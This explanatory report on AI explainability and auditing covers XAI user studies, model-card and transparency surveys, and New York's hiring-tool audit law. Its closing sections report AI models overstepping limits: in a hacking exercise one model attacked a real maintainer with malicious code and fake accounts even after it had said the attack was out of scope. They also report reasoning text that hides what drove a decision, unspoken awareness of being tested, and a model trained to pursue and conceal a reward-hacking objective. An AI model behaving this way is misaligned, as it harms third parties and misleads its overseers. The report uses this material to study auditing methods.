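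Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at, and their other two experiments are consistent with this. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments essentially eliminated the difference between the groups. Anna's bank could easily copy both ideas by asking loan officers for their own view before showing them the score, and by flagging every self-employed applicant, since nobody tested the model on that group.

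### Staff who decide with a model's advice

Loan officers need to know when to overrule the model. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people decide this. Online workers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. The AI was roughly as accurate as the workers. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or short written arguments for the law school questions.

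On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights supporting the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, adding explanations of any type did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence.

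These averages combine two opposite effects. An explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the law school questions, but it still helped on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations for both leading answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

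Participants liked some of the explanations anyway. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw highlights chosen by an expert found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure. If the bank surveyed its loan officers, it might well conclude that the explanations had improved their decisions even if they had not.

In 2020, Bansal and colleagues found no program that could write reasonable arguments about the law school questions, so one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. Language models can now do this in seconds, so the result is more relevant than it was then. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tests whether people rely on AI recommendations more appropriately when they read a language model's analysis of the recommendations instead of an explanation. Given Anna's application and the bank's refusal, a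 language model could write a paragraph about the risks of lending to her, which might help a loan officer think about the case. But if the language model has no access to the scoring model's weights, it will probably write about income and debt even for an applicant who was refused because of their postcode, so an auditor could not use the paragraph as evidence of how the scoring model works.

In most later experiments, explanations added little to performance. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on classification tasks. The table gives the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average results measured in standard deviations.

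| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, only examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
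| The same, only counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If results follow a normal distribution, a gain of 0.52 standard deviations from advice would lift the average person above about 70% of those without it. The further gain of 0.09 from an explanation would lift the average person with advice above only 54% of those who had advice alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice and very little from the explanation. The studies with a high risk of bias reported the largest gain from explanations, 0.28.

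The differences between the last three rows could easily be due to chance, so they are a poor guide to which kind of explanation a bank should choose. Haag also counts anchors (if-then rules) as counterfactuals. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with saliency maps, similarly found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the outcomes but the choice of explanation had surprisingly little effect.

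Online workers may not behave like people who review cases for a living. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud detection company. The cases came from four public data sets and from real financial transactions. Participants saw a model's score for each case, either alone or with an explanation produced by one of eight versions of Shapley values. They decided whether the case was risky, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

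None of the eight versions significantly changed accuracy, but three raised confidence. Conditional Shapley values, for example, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. Professional analysts were not significantly more accurate than the other participants.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Their evidence is incomplete, because people can become more confident without following bad advice more often. The estimates of accuracy are also imprecise. If participants were right in 80% of cases without an explanation, the results for conditional values would be compatible with anything from about 73% to 85% with one. The study's comparison of technical measures with participants' opinions of the explanations is more useful, as a warning to certifiers. Explanations that did better on the usual measures, such as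 deletion tests, did not seem clearer to participants or make them more confident, so a certifier who wants to know whether staff understand the bank's charts has to test the staff.

Working conditions in all these experiments also differ from a loan officer's. Bansal and colleagues told people after every review whether they had been right, and paid them an average of $3.35 for 13 minutes' work. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out about the people she turned down. She may also have targets to meet and an applicant sitting in front of her. Without feedback she could come to rely on the model more, or she could become more careful because a mistake affects someone she has met. Only studies that follow officers for months could settle this.

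### Applicants: feeling informed and being able to act

Much of the research on affected persons compares counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which state what led to a decision. *Features of Explainability* (2022), by Warren, Keane and Byrne, describes an experiment in which 127 people saw counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or plain descriptions of a system's decisions. Those who saw counterfactuals reported much higher satisfaction (by 0.76 standard deviations) and trust (by 0.88) than those who saw causal explanations. People even preferred the plain descriptions to the causal explanations.

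Satisfaction and understanding do not always go together. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an earlier study in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions of the AI's decisions, compared with simpler approaches. In another, by Wang and Yin, people predicted the decisions better but did not reliably become more confident.

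Prediction is the better measure, but the result depends on which cases the researcher asks about. According to her letter, Anna would have received the loan with an income of 52,500 euros. If a researcher asked her about someone with her debt and postcode who earns 50,000 euros, she would correctly predict a refusal. But the bank would lend to that person if they lived at an address with average postcode risk, and Anna couldn't predict that from her letter. If the researcher varied only income, the letter would get a perfect score.

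Anna may also want to correct her data, contest the decision or qualify next time. Measures of satisfaction, trust and prediction do not directly show whether an explanation helps her do any of these. To test whether explanations help people correct their data, a researcher could give people letters based on applications that contain a typing error and count how many find it. To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, the researcher could ask them to write objections and have lawyers judge these without knowing which letter each person received.

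In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues tested whether people notice that a model discriminates, which is close to measuring whether they can contest its decisions. They recruited 818 adults online, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw seven decisions by a loan model that favoured men and answered questions, first about what the model had decided and which inputs had mattered, then about bias and trust. In the first part, 438 people each saw one of six displays. These included ELI5 (a table of each input's contribution) and ceteris paribus profiles (plots of how the output changes with one input while the others stay the same).

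| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The researchers standardised the order and size of the contributions across the displays, so the table compares ways of presenting an explanation and offers little evidence on whether LIME or SHAP is the better method. People showed much better understanding when a display stated each input's effect than when they had to infer it.

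Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with their actual scores (0.33). Those who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), which is the right response to a model that discriminates. They seem to have trusted it less because they noticed the bias, since understanding no longer predicted trust once the analysis controlled for perceived bias.

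In follow-up experiments with another 380 people, a fairer model raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. But trust also rose by 0.19 standard deviations when the model stayed biased and only the display changed to make the bias less noticeable. A bank that tested several letters and kept the one customers trusted most could unintentionally choose the one that best conceals its use of postcodes, even if every number in the letter were correct. A regulator deciding whether explanations are "clear and meaningful" under Article 86 should therefore not accept customer trust or satisfaction as proof.

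The participants were reading about strangers, and none of them had lost a loan. Someone in Anna's position might read the letter more carefully than they did, or stop after the first line.

### Auditors and regulators

None of the individual experiments described here tested auditors, regulators or judges in their own work. The fraud analysts come closest, but they judged single cases, whereas an auditor judges a system and may be able to run it.

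Two experiments gave people a task more like an audit by asking them to decide whether a model was fit for use. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people did not rate the model as less ready when the plots were rearranged. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations turned people against the flawed dog classifier only when they already knew about possible false cues. The note about unusual apartments helped in a similar way. These results suggest that an auditor will get more out of explanations if she starts with a specific suspicion, such as that the bank uses postcodes, than if she looks through a hundred letters for anything strange.

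Researchers could test this on auditors. They could invent several banks, some of which refuse people because of their postcodes, and give each auditor a file with a model card and a sample of letters. Some auditors would also get a list of suspicions to check, or access to the model. The researchers would count how many discriminating banks each group caught and how many innocent ones it accused. Yoo's similar experiment with swapped readouts used a language model as the auditor, and people could take the same kind of test.

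Such a trial would need about 93 auditors in each group if each auditor reviewed one file. This assumes that half of the auditors catch the problem without the list and 70% catch it with the list, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. They could use fewer auditors if each one reviewed many short files, as in the fraud study, where each participant reviewed about 100 cases.

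## Explanations and documentation found in deployed systems

Many developers have never written the complete file that every auditor in such a trial would receive. Researchers have counted how often developers fill in model cards, scored AI companies on what they disclose, and searched hundreds of employers' websites for audits that the law requires. These methods are useful for finding what is missing, but much less useful for checking whether the existing documents are accurate.

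### Model cards

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models that were on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111, or 43%, had a model card, but the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used a program to search each card for words typical of each section.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
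|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model and rarely said how well it worked or where it failed, which an auditor needs to know. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, discussed results. Those results were usually totals for a whole test set, so a card like that would not have shown that Anna's bank approves 39% of applicants in the riskier postcodes and 61% in the others.

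The environmental section was becoming more common, mainly because software was writing it. In 542 of the 639 model cards that had one, the text appeared to come from a tool that builds models and automatically writes part of the card. Developers may fill in more fields if doing so takes no effort, so a regulator who wants a particular number in every card could start by asking the makers of such tools to add it.

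*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 newer cards. Over 90% included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but more than 80% contained nothing on interpretability. This suggests that explanations are still among the things developers are least likely to document. The figure for evaluations can't be compared directly with the 15% found three years earlier, because the two studies used different samples and criteria.

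Liang and colleagues also tested whether model cards affect downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote long, detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none, taking 40 minutes on average. Downloads then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. It is encouraging that a card takes so little time to write, but the employee presumably hadn't built most of these models. A keyword search cannot distinguish such a card from one written by the people who ran the tests, and it would probably count a limitations section as complete even if it said only "we know of no limitations."

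### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the developers of these models on 100 transparency indicators. The latest scores are from December 2025.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
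| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the fall in scores after 2024 as a reversal of earlier progress, but some of the change comes from the method. In 2023 the researchers used only public information, and in 2024 they let companies submit reports containing new disclosures, which raised the scores. According to Stanford CRFM's official summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy.

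Evidence that doesn't depend on the indicators also suggests a decline. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but did not disclose them in 2025.

In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses. This may have raised their scores because business customers can ask for documents before they sign a contract. Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee transparency, since DeepSeek and Alibaba both do so and scored 32 and 26.

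The gaps in what companies disclose about testing matter most to an auditor. Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models but often omit details that an outsider would need to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses how much of the test material was also in the training data, so a reader can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had been trained on the answers.

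The indicators also show how far documentation is from the explanations that people like Anna want. No indicator covers whether a company can explain a particular output. The closest concerns "intermediate tokens", the text that some models generate before their final answer. Because the scores depend on what companies publish or report, a company would presumably get the same point for disclosing a wrong figure for its energy use as for disclosing the right one.

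Public registers of government algorithms have a similar weakness. New York City publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools that its agencies use. City & State (2026) reports that a state audit in August found that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson replied that the March list contained a record number of tools. Agencies may be using more tools or reporting more of the ones they already had, and the list doesn't show which.

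### What New York employers publish about hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. It applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

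The summary reports *impact ratios*. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the highest rate gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. The audit does the same for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

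In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The researchers counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice to candidates.

The employers in this 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some had no such tool, and some may have sent their notices by email. In addition, the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including human ones. One employer could therefore need an audit while another using identical software did not. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether there should have been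 one. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring employers without a covered tool to publish a statement saying so, which an inspector could then check.

The published results may also be better than typical ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed separately by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, and possibly most, had ratios below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to post it. An employer with a bad result would have reason to do this, because the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, while publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination.

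Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough. They also read the reports closely and found several problems:

- In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 20 more people, whose sex nobody recorded, apply in the example above. If all of them are women and the tool rejects them, the ratio for women is 0.67. If it selects them all, the ratio is 1. Using this kind of extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.
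- The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function.
- Employers may pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.
- Some reports contained a selection rate that didn't match the numbers of applicants and selected candidates in the same table. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition.

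A careful reader can catch the errors in the last group with a calculator. But if a report lists 40 of 100 women as selected when the tool selected 30, the selection rate will still match the reported counts. Only someone with access to the employer's records could find that error.

### Why an impact ratio explains neither the model nor a decision

Suppose a similar law applied to lenders and covered postcodes. Anna's bank would publish approval rates of 39% and 61% and a ratio of 0.64. These figures would be a useful warning, but they wouldn't show how the model works. Another bank might use the formula 2 × income − 2 × debt, which leaves out postcode. If income and postcode risk had a correlation of about −0.47 among its applicants, and debt was unrelated to either, it would publish the same ratio. Anna's bank could close the gap by removing postcode from its model, but the second bank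 would have to decide whether it can justify relying so heavily on income.

The ratio wouldn't help Anna understand her refusals either. The bank's ratio was 0.64 both times, although the bank would have refused her first application even at an address with average risk and refused the second only because of her postcode.

An audit may not describe how the bank uses the model. For tools that produce scores, Local Law 144 requires auditors to report the share of each group that scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If a stricter bank used the same model as Anna's but lent only to people who scored at least 3, it would approve about 9% of applicants in the riskier half of postcodes and 22% in the other half. The ratio between its approval rates would be 0.42, but the auditor would report 0.64 because the median score would still be 0.

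### What reviews of enforcement found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied on complaints to enforce the law, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published. This isn't surprising, since a rejected candidate would first have to suspect that the employer used a tool and then work out whether the law covered it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed companies. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department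 had found one. Some of the 17 may involve the same company, and some may not be violations.

The large disagreement between the city and the state still matters for certification, because checking whether a document is on a website should be one of an inspector's easiest tasks. They may have disagreed because the department's reviews were careless or because it was unclear which tools the law covered.

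DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised improvements. DCI conducts bias audits itself, so it benefits from stricter enforcement. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. That forecast is about the agency in general, and it is too early to know how much of the effort will go toward hiring tools.

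Some improvements would need a change in the law. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for the reports, partly because the city has no central collection. They also noticed employers and auditors replacing old reports with new ones at the same web address, so researchers can compare years only if someone saved the earlier version. They recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency for publication and that old versions stay available. These changes wouldn't make the reports more accurate, but researchers could spend their time checking the reports instead of finding them.

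### What candidates and customers receive

The notices and audit reports in New York are partly meant to help job candidates decide whether to apply. Even trained students struggled to find them. They clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice and 19 when looking for an audit report. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports actually were. Some supposed notices were statements that the employer did not use automated tools.

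A candidate who found the right documents would still learn little. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports contained enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply, and only three notices mentioned the types of data the tool collected and used. The law doesn't require employers to offer a human assessment instead, so often the only way to avoid the tool is not to apply for the job.

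People with a legal right to an explanation can also have trouble getting one. CK, the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case, won in an Austrian court but still had to wait for the EU's highest court to clarify what the firm had to tell her. A single lawsuit doesn't show how such requests usually turn out, because people who get a satisfactory answer have no reason to sue.

A company may not have a good explanation to give. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a fraud detection system that processed 50,000 financial transactions a day. Auditors asked why the system had denied one transaction. The team had SHAP and LIME but could not show that its explanation met the required standard. Pathak later scored a sample of decisions on how much of the prediction the top SHAP inputs covered, whether SHAP and LIME ranked the inputs similarly, and whether similar cases received similar explanations over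 time. On the day of the audit, 23% of decisions fell below the chosen threshold. In the riskiest category, 62% did.

These figures are weak evidence because they come from one system, and Pathak designed both the measure and the threshold. The score also penalises disagreement between SHAP and LIME, which can give different answers even when both are right. But the basic problem is plausible and doesn't depend on the score. The company monitored the accuracy of its predictions, which was above 98%, but not the quality of its explanations.

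One possible reason is that companies often introduce explanation software for their own engineers. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) and found that most explanations in use served engineers debugging a model, not the people affected by its decisions. That study is older than most of the legal duties described here, so companies may now use explanations differently.

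### What auditors lack

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) of the audit firm Eticas report difficulties including the law's data requirements, its metrics and the reliability of the data. They had built software to automate audits of hiring tools, so they had to turn every vague instruction into a definite calculation. They also sell this kind of service, which gives them an interest in better-defined audits.

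*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, notes that New York's rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, how to interpret it, or whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process around it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same employer and report different results without either making a mistake. Some auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that such loose rules would help dishonest companies choose convenient results.

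Access is difficult partly because the law places duties on employers, but most of them rent their tools from software vendors. Wright and colleagues point out that employers and the auditors they hire typically have no direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. If Anna's bank rented its model on similar terms, its auditor could compare approval rates using the bank's own records, but might have no way to check which past loans the vendor had used to train it or why the vendor had included postcode.

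Japanese experts raised many of the same issues just after New York's law came into force. Ema and colleagues list the lack of performance standards, the shortage of qualified auditors, and the use of data and software from outside the audited company. They add that companies have little incentive to undergo an audit, and that clients may expect more assurance than an audit can provide. Their report covers AI audits generally, with recruitment as its case study. Japan had no law that specifically required AI audits, so these problems can't all result from how New York wrote its rules.

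A legal requirement gives companies a reason to buy an audit, but not necessarily a strict one, because in New York the employer chooses and pays the auditor. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, sometimes when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues, who collected published audits, found none in which this auditor had failed a tool. The tools may all have been good, the auditor may have been lenient, or employers may not have published the failures.

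## Controlled audits of language models

Outsiders can't judge an auditor who never fails a hiring tool, because they don't know what was wrong with the tools. Researchers studying audits of language models, the systems behind chatbots, avoid this problem by training a flaw into a model and asking auditors who don't know about it to find it. The planted cues in image classifiers served the same purpose.

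Language models also change what people use as an explanation. Suppose Anna's bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and decides. Nobody can read the model's billions of weights as a rule about income and debt. But the model works in text, which gives an auditor three new things to read.

- A *self-explanation* is the model's answer when someone asks why it produced an output. It resembles a local explanation, or a counterfactual one if the question is what would have changed the decision.
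- *Reasoning text*, often called the chain of thought, is what many models write before their final answer. It also resembles a local explanation, and partly an event log, because it exists before the decision does and the bank can store it.
- A *translated activation* is a description in words of the numbers inside the network at one point in a text. It resembles a local explanation from a surrogate, because a second model, trained for the purpose, writes it.

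All three usually concern one output at a time. An auditor has to combine many of them to get a global explanation, and she needs the provider's documents as much as before.

A language model's explanations of its own decisions need to be tested for faithfulness as much as SHAP values do, even though they read like something a person might say. A model that refused a loan applicant because of her postcode could still give her income as the reason, because it learned from human writing and that is the reason a human lender would write.

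### Counting how often a model mentions a hint

Researchers can test reasoning text without knowing how the model works. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, though a few answers would have changed without it. They then count how often the reasoning text mentions the hint.

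In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These figures are dated because newer models have replaced both. An auditor could still run the same test at Anna's bank, with the postcode as the hint. The auditor would submit each application once with a low-risk postcode and once with a high-risk one, keep the applications where the decision changed, and count how often the reasoning mentions the postcode.

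Suppose the rate is 25% and, as with the bank's formula, postcode decides the outcome for 11% of applicants. If Anna is one of them, there is a 75% chance that the reasoning in her case doesn't mention her postcode. But about one transcript in 36 would mention a postcode that had decided the outcome, so an auditor who read 108 transcripts chosen at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reasoning text can therefore be good evidence that the model uses postcodes even if it is weak evidence about Anna's refusal. This method works only if the omissions are more or less random. If the model never writes about postcodes, the auditor will find no mention of them however many transcripts she reads.

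More recent measurements give little reason to expect reasoning text to become more complete as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that needs fewer written steps can leave more of its work out of the text, even if no one trained it to conceal anything.

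### When a model's answers and its actions disagree

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

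The model had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much this belief mattered. They took a summary of the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. From each edited summary, they had the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with another program generating fake responses so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they used the same summaries but asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

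Once the researchers had added about four statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, perhaps partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment. The size of the gap between the models' answers and actions also depends on the question, and the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The instructions also appeared in a summary rather than in the prompt, where a real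 user would normally put them and a model might follow them more reliably. These caveats don't explain why Mythos 5 changed its answers but not its actions.

In the runs where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Compared with the other models, Mythos 5 more often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. An auditor who read only the reasoning could conclude that the model had considered whether the maintainer was real and made an honest mistake.

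The hint test examines cases where the text leaves out a cause of the answer, while the AISI experiment examines cases where the model's stated judgement fails to predict what it does. Anna's bank could run into both failures. For example, its model might correctly answer that refusing someone because of their address is unfair, but still refuse people for that reason.

The bank could still use self-explanations as suggestions to test. If the model wrote that it had refused Anna because of her debt, the bank could lower the debt in her application, run the model again and see whether the decision changed. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the bank would need to run each version repeatedly, perhaps 20 times, and compare the approval rates. It could then base its letter on how the model behaved in these runs rather than on the model's own explanation.

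### Translating internal activity into words

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token the model reads or writes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses "reader" for any method that turns an activation into text. Two kinds of reader are now common in audits, and both start from copies of the audited model.

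An *activation oracle* answers questions about a model's activation, such as whether the person writing to the model seems to be a student. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained these oracles on varied questions with known answers and found that they matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks.

A *natural language autoencoder* needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first writes a short description z of an activation h. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. If ĥ(z) is the reconstruction, training minimises

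‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Leaving important information out of a description makes the reconstruction worse, so the first model learns to include it. But the formula rewards whatever helps the second model, whether or not it is true or useful to an auditor. In principle, the first model could do well by repeating the text that produced the activation.

Anthropic used these autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model seemed to treat a conversation as a test without saying so in writing. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the autoencoders' translations indicated such awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model had never mentioned a test in writing. The same measure gave 4% on ordinary conversations, presumably mostly noise, so a figure just above 5% means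 little by itself. Better evidence is that the measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers varied how realistic the tests were.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presents three tests of how far an auditor can trust a translation, all built around Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

- *Hidden knowledge.* The researchers gave Qwen essays and asked it for the writer's native language, among other things. Under almost every wording of the questions, it answered more accurately from translations of its own activations than from the text itself.
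- *Invented facts.* Qwen had to look up a record with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it made up a result without disclosing this. Translations could contain phrases such as "mock license records".
- *Influence of a hint.* Qwen saw 30 questions with the right answer marked and then one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, a second language model had to judge from the translation whether the mark was to blame. The researchers knew the answer because they had also run the question without the mark.

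The test with the hint is the closest to an audit question about Anna, because it measures whether the model would have decided otherwise if one thing had been different. The translations also improved least on this test. Scores rose early in training and then stayed about the same, whatever the researchers changed. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with another input. They point to other work in which autoencoders and similar tools did no better than the bare transcript at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. This limitation matters little to an auditor, since anyone who can read a model's activations can normally also run it with a different postcode.

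False statements are a bigger problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that autoencoders make verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. Bazzani and Mossing substantially reduced the problem by rewarding true claims in a short final phase of training, but the descriptions became vague when they applied the reward for longer. Claims about the text are also the easiest kind to check. If a description states that the model regards Anna as unreliable, the auditor can't check that against the text.

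An oracle's failure to mention something doesn't prove much either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can describe, and examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle that never mentioned postcodes might be unable to describe them. Before relying on an oracle, the auditor should test it on applications where she already knows that the postcode decided the outcome.

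Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a much simpler kind of reader, an improved "lens" that uses a single linear calculation at each layer to pick out the concepts a model is working with. It produces words instead of sentences, so an auditor has less to misread.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported the best-known blind audit of a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with a hidden objective of getting high scores from the *reward models* that rate answers during training, including by exploiting their errors. They trained it on invented documents about these errors, including a supposed tendency to score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

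Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three could use its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective. The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model in unusual ways, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which split activations into thousands of features that people can often interpret.

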